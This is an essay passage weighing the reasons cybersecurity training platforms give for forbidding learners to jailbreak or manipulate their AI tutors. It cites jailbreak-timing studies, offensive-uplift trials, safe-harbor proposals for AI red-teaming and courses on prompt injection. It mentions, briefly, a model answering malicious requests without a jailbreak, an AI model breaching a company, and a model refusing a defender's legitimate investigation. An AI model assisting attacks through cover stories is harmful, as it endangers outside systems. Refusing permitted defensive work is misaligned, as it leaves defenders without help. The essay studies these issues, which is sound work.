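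A training platform also can't get approval and pass the wider access on through its tutor. Anthropic requires separate approval for every product that serves customers, and it doesn't yet accept applications for products, such as tutors, in which customers can prompt the model themselves. A tutor built on Claude therefore has to work within the ordinary safeguards. According to Anthropic's October guidance, *Cyber Verification Program*, these may interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing, which are both standard course subjects.

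Verified access can work for training in a more controlled setting. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise in which participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre organized the exercise and could decide who took part, which a platform can't do if it lets anyone register with an email address.

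### How much effort it takes to defeat the protections

AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The time varies greatly by subject, even for the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful requests.

Developers have since paid more attention to cybersecurity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested its security safeguards and again found a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic ones. It took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how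 well the final version worked.

Six hours is a serious obstacle for a learner who only wants the answer to a lab, since solving the lab honestly would often be quicker. It matters very little to a criminal group that spends weeks on a single victim. The figure also covers only the time needed to find a jailbreak, not the time needed to use one that somebody else has published.

These times come from specialists, and the UK AI Security Institute expects novices would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But it has also found that safeguards can cover a subject unevenly, and that models sometimes answer a malicious request without a jailbreak. A platform therefore can't assume its tutor is as hard to misuse as the longest of these times implies. It would have to test the tutor with its own labs and prompt, and with the kinds of question its learners ask.

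## Why platforms prohibit manipulation, and the objections

Hack The Box, Immersive and Skillable all forbid learners from manipulating their AI assistants, but none gives a reason for that rule in its policy. Hack The Box states aims for its policy as a whole: protecting the platform's integrity, setting ethical and legal boundaries, safeguarding the community, complying with the law, and supporting its business customers. Immersive and Skillable only list what users may not do.

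TryHackMe explains more of its general rules. It protects flags and solutions because a challenge "that everyone already has the answer to teaches nobody anything". It also forbids users to harm anyone with what they learn. It admits that it can't enforce this rule by technical means, but calls it the reason for all the preceding rules. Outside security training, Khan Academy forbids users to trick its tutor, Khanmigo, into ignoring its safety rules. It doesn't explain this rule, but it does explain the rules listed next to it, against cheating and sharing private details, by the need to learn and to protect privacy.

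A platform's reasons for prohibiting manipulation matter when a learner appeals a penalty. Hack The Box promises that every penalty will be proportionate and "necessary to achieve a legitimate aim". A learner banned for tricking an AI tutor into revealing a flag could argue that she endangered nobody. Whether that is a good defence depends on what the rule is for.

Five arguments could justify the rule. Four build on aims that at least one company states for its rules in general. The other, a duty to the model developer, is an inference from how the companies get their models.

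### Harm to people outside the platform

The argument from harm is the most obvious one:

- Some learners want to attack systems whose owners haven't agreed to it.
- By manipulating the assistant, they can get help that it would otherwise withhold.
- That help makes their attacks more likely to succeed.
- Prohibiting manipulation stops some of them.
- Therefore, the platform should prohibit manipulation.

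The cases that Google and Anthropic reported leave little doubt that some people lie to AI assistants to get help with attacks. It is much less certain that the help makes a difference, especially to a beginner.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial that RAND, a non-profit research organization, ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with some technical background. They attempted three "attack chains", each a series of steps that made up a complete attack.

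On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but neither this result nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is small. Each group had about 78 people. Even if all of them had attempted the same challenge and about half had finished it, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would still have been around 16 percentage points either way, and dividing people by skill makes it wider. So the trial could easily have missed an improvement that would matter a great deal across thousands of learners.

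AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave participants some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. A beginners' course provides much the same to anyone who enrols, and no one has to manipulate an AI to get it.

Newer systems have made these results out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what participants with chatbots had failed to do in eight hours.

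This second study had no novices and no control group, so it shows what the agent can do but doesn't measure its effect on people. Nobody was trying to detect or stop the attack, either. Even so, the study is a strong reason not to rely on the small effects in the trial. It also suggests that the risk depends on whether the assistant can act. A learner has to carry out a chatbot's advice herself, and in the trial most people couldn't do so on the harder challenges.

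A much larger comparison suggests the opposite about who benefits. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes an analysis of 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents in Hack The Box's three-day NeuroGrid contest. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams made sizeable gains while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

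Teams registered for one category or the other, so those with AI may have differed from the rest in skill or preparation. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells training to security managers, the intended readers of its report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. Although the contest had many more participants than the trial, it is weaker evidence about novices.

A ban on manipulation affects only the difference between the help an assistant gives freely and the help it gives when someone tricks it. None of these studies quite measures that difference, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't, or AI with people. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so refusals slowed people down. It remains unknown how much further a successful jailbreak would have taken them.

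### Attackers can get help elsewhere

Even if the withheld help is useful, an attacker may not need to get it from a training platform. Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, argued in August 2026 that attackers don't need to jailbreak a model, because they can choose one that doesn't refuse them. It names GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as capable models with far fewer restrictions. It adds that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after being banned by developers.

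Cisco Talos says defenders face a "safety penalty" instead. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Cisco Talos notes that most organizations couldn't have switched so quickly.

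The objection is even stronger against a training platform than against a developer. A tutor that gives hints for one lab is a poor tool for a real intrusion, and an attacker who can run an open-weight model has little reason to spend hours tricking the tutor. But GTG-1002 and the thief who stole from the Mexican government both invented cover stories to use Claude, although less restricted models already existed. Convenience and the quality of the answers evidently influenced their choice.

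Cisco Talos is also criticizing guardrails, not rules against lying to get past them. It wants models to have safeguards, but it wants each organization to control its own, which is roughly what a platform does when it writes a tutor's system prompt. Still, the criticism is a reason not to punish a learner who lies to get past a mistaken refusal. If she was studying malware in an assigned lab, she obtained only what the course meant to teach her, and nobody outside the lab was at risk.

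A platform might reply that it is responsible for what its own assistant does, regardless of what others supply. A pharmacist who never checks prescriptions isn't excused because another pharmacy doesn't check them either. This is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from preventing attacks to responsibility, and it places greater demands on the platform's safeguards than on its learners.

### The courses already teach the techniques

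Withholding information from a learner can seem odd when the next lesson will explain it. TryHackMe advertises real tools and techniques, and a learner can use them on any system after logging off. If the assistant only repeats the course, manipulating it does not add to the danger.

This objection is right about much of what a tutor withholds. A learner who tricks the tutor into revealing the solution to a beginner's lab could have waited for someone to publish a walkthrough. The objection fails when the tutor does work that the course leaves to the learner, such as adapting an exploit to a real server. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code written by better programmers, and that an agent can now write it on demand.

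The distinction between teaching and doing supports a narrower rule than the platforms have. The argument from harm gives a good reason to forbid tricking an assistant into planning an attack on a named company, but hardly any reason to forbid tricking it into explaining a lesson before the course reaches it.

### Rules bind only the honest

One objection to the claim that a prohibition reduces manipulation is that an acceptable use policy will not deter someone willing to break into a company's network. This is probably true of determined criminals, who can register another account if they lose one.

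Other learners have more to lose. A student who has paid for a course and wants a career in security could lose her certificates, and possibly her job if her employer bought the access. She may also be unsure whether "testing" the tutor is acceptable in a community that admires clever break-ins, and a clear rule removes that doubt. If a learner ignores the rule, the platform can close the account because of the deception, without having to show that an attack followed.

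The objections to the argument from harm compound one another, which a simple product makes visible:

attacks prevented = N × d × u × (1 − s)

Suppose that 100 in every million learners would manipulate the assistant to attack a real system (N), that the ban deters 20% of them (d), and that 90% of those deterred would get equally good help elsewhere (s). These three figures are invented. Suppose also that the assistant's help raises their chance of success (u) by 18 percentage points, the gain novices made on RAND's easiest chain. The ban then prevents 0.36 successful attacks per million learners, or 1.8 if only half of those deterred could find equal help elsewhere.

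Nobody knows the true values of the four factors, but the benefit is small unless all of them are favourable. A small benefit may still justify having a rule, since a rule takes a platform almost no effort to write. But a small benefit is a poor justification for a heavy penalty when a learner's conversation had nothing to do with a real target.

### Honest learning and credentials

The second argument has nothing to do with outsiders:

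- Points and certificates are useful only if they reflect what a learner can do.
- A manipulated assistant can do the work for her.
- Prohibiting manipulation makes this less common.
- Therefore, the platform should prohibit manipulation.

The platforms' own words give the most support here. Hack The Box requires that learners understand the techniques they used, can explain why a solution works, and can reproduce the reasoning independently. A learner who talked the tutor into handing over the flag may fail all three requirements.

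But she doesn't need the platform's tutor to cheat. If a general coding agent can solve RAND's challenges in under an hour, it can presumably solve many labs too, and rules about the tutor don't affect it. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut*, a white paper based on six years of logs from a competition platform, reports that the way participants interacted with challenges began to change measurably in 2023, and that the change accelerated through 2025 and into 2026. The timing is consistent with AI use, but logs can't show how much of the change is due to it.

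Platforms have other rules for outside help. Besides Hack The Box's ban on automating assessed work, TryHackMe forbids learners to give an AI agent their credentials and let it work through the platform. The rule against manipulation covers the remaining case, in which a learner uses the platform's own AI tool. It would be inconsistent to forbid outside agents but allow learners to deceive the built-in tutor.

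But rules alone won't keep a certificate meaningful. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, observe that educators who allow AI use still lack validated competition designs and fair ways to evaluate the results. OffSec's OSAI exam for AI red teamers (specialists who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses) avoids part of the problem by testing AI use as one of the skills. OffSec also requires a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. The report doesn't prove that candidates worked alone, but they aren't expected to.

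The argument is also weaker for ungraded practice. An adult who pays for a lab and tricks the tutor into solving it has mostly wasted her own money. She harms others only if she shares the answer, or if the result counts toward a leaderboard or a progress report that an employer reads. A platform may still want to protect learners from their own impatience, as teachers do, but a reminder or a smaller hint would do that better than a sanction.

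### Duties to the model developer

A platform that rents its model has promises to keep:

- The developer supplies the model on condition that its customers don't get around its safeguards.
- The platform's learners use the model under the platform's account.
- The platform can keep its promise only if learners are bound by it too.
- Therefore, the platform should prohibit manipulation.

A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in the documentation of Databricks, a data company, forbids "circumventing our safeguards". Skillable runs its Mentor on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service under its own subscription, so a learner's jailbreak would reach Microsoft as Skillable's traffic. If Microsoft responded by suspending the subscription, every learner would lose the Mentor. Immersive evidently anticipates a similar risk, since it makes customers liable for "vendor penalties" that their autonomous agents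 cause.

The weak point is that much of what the platforms forbid falls outside their duty to the model's developer. A developer cares about malware and attacks on real systems, but has no obvious interest in whether a tutor gives away a flag. A platform that ran an open-weight model on its own servers might owe nobody such a duty, depending on the model's licence.

A contractual duty may leave a platform no choice but to prohibit manipulation, but it doesn't show that the developer's condition is a good one. That depends on the developer's reasons, which mostly concern harm.

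Some exercises make the duty harder to uphold. According to Immersive's *Use of AI in our labs*, the company's lab on prompt injection attacks uses OpenAI's models directly. Learners there try to defeat instructions that Immersive wrote for the exercise, which needn't involve bypassing OpenAI's safeguards. Immersive's permission for the exercise couldn't excuse a learner who went on to extract working malware from the same chatbot. For some labs that use Google's models, Immersive limits the damage a learner can do on the company's account by issuing access keys that expire quickly, limit the number of requests and work only from inside the lab.

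### Security of the platform and its users

Skillable's ban on jailbreaking stands directly above its ban on using the Mentor to extract lab credentials or other learners' data. The placing suggests a fourth argument:

- An assistant may have access to secrets, or to tools that affect other people.
- Someone who manipulates it can misuse that access.
- Prohibiting manipulation reduces the risk.
- Therefore, the platform should prohibit manipulation.

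A well-built assistant has little access that an attacker could misuse. KAI, for instance, can't look up who is asking. Immersive's (2026) document on its platform's AI, due to take effect on 2 November, focuses on data boundaries and control mechanisms. If such boundaries hold, a successful jailbreak doesn't expose anyone's data.

But companies make mistakes, and a platform can't know in advance which of its boundaries has a flaw. A ban is a sensible backup, just as a shop with good locks still forbids customers to try the stockroom door. The ban also helps limit costs, since manipulation by trial and error can use a lot of paid computing.

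The most serious objection to this argument is that the ban may make the platform less secure, because it prohibits learners who are unusually good at finding flaws from looking for them. TryHackMe itself says that, given who its users are, "responsible reports are one of the most useful things we receive".

Researchers have made the same complaint about AI developers for some years. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who reveal flaws. A talk published by FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that researchers fear hurting their chances of a job at those companies, and that the companies choose which researchers can join their access programmes. In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that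 no major developer of foundation models (large models that others build on) offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

The usual proposal is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes through which companies receive reports of flaws, published a standard version for AI in January. A company that adopts it agrees to:

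- treat good-faith AI research as authorized
- refrain from legal action against the researcher
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid the research
- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that HackerOne thought the framework necessary because, according to its chief legal officer, the US Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't necessarily cover all research on AI. Much of that research concerns unexpected behaviour and involves no break-in.

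It is unclear who has adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement names no adopter, and although it lists Anthropic as a customer, that doesn't imply adoption. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of such research. OpenAI selects outside testers by application and commissions their work, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who look for a reportable vulnerability, take only the steps needed to prove it, and notify the company before publishing. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

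Hack The Box's current policy contains no such promise for AI, but the company already takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne, so adopting the framework would be fairly easy. But the framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A platform could authorize tests of its tutor's system prompt and tools, but it might not be able to authorize tests of the underlying model on behalf of that model's developer.

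The research objection therefore doesn't defeat the ban on uninvited manipulation, but it does show that platforms should also tell learners how to get permission to test the assistant. Otherwise, the ban keeps the people most likely to report an insecure assistant's faults from looking for them.

### The habit of asking permission first

The last argument treats the rule as part of the course:

- Permission is the main difference between a penetration tester and a criminal.
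- Habits formed in training carry over into work.
- A rule against attacking the assistant without permission exercises the habit.
- Therefore, the platform should prohibit manipulation.

The professional norm is to get permission before testing a system. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, researchers who are unsure whether something counts as good-faith research should find out, where possible, before they do it. TryHackMe's rule on written permission reflects the same norm. An AI tutor is a convenient first test of the habit of asking first, because it is always available, looks breakable, and feels harmless to attack.

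It is unclear whether the habit carries over. No platform offers evidence that learners who obey its rules later behave better at work. Many people also accept such policies without reading them, and learners can't pick up a habit from a rule they don't know about. The argument would be much stronger if platforms explained the rule in the course, for instance by having learners write a request for permission before an exercise.

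The platforms can also look inconsistent here, because they sell the skills that they forbid learners to use on their own assistants. TryHackMe's *Become the AI security hire every org needs* advertises 25 lessons on attacking and defending live AI models, starting with a first prompt injection. TryHackMe's AI1 certification has 13 practical scenarios. Immersive says its Offensive AI Ranges, practice networks for teams that attack systems with AI, also cover how models' guardrails obstruct that work.

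OffSec goes furthest. Its OSAI exam gives candidates 24 hours to attack a simulated company that uses AI, and they need 75 of the 100 points available across eight machines to pass. OffSec's published scores imply that five of these are AI-focused machines worth 15 points each, and that the other three are worth 25 points together. To pass, a candidate therefore has to break into at least four machines through their AI.

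These courses don't contradict the ban. OffSec owns the exam environment, dedicates it to one candidate at a time, and asks the candidate to attack it. Likewise, the same platforms teach learners to break into web servers but forbid them to break into the billing system. Immersive's exception for permitted exercises applies the same principle to chatbots.

A platform that sells courses on jailbreaking can't defend the ban by claiming that jailbreaking is too dangerous for learners to know about. The courses also make it harder for learners to see what they may attack. In a web server lab, the target has its own address, but a practice chatbot and the tutor may be two similar chat windows on one screen. If a platform wants learners to ask permission first, it has to make clear which of the two they already have permission to attack.

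### If AI help improves novices' attacks only slightly

The argument from harm would be much weaker if the true improvement were small. The claim that a platform is responsible for its own assistant would remain, and so would a concern about agents, because the RAND trial gave its participants chatbots and the later tests show how much more an agent can do alone.

The argument from credentials would mostly still hold, although it depends partly on AI being able to help with labs. If AI were no help with a lab, a manipulated tutor couldn't solve it either. But the tutor's instructions may include the lab author's complete solution, which a learner could extract even if the model could never have worked it out. Sperisen and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that current models are that weak.

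A platform would still be bound by its contract with its supplier even if the forbidden act turned out to be fairly harmless. But the developer might have less reason to insist on the condition, and could relax it.

The other two arguments wouldn't change. Another learner's data is equally private whether or not the person who extracts it could break into a company. A beginner who attacks the tutor has still attacked a system without its owner's permission, even if they gain nothing from it.
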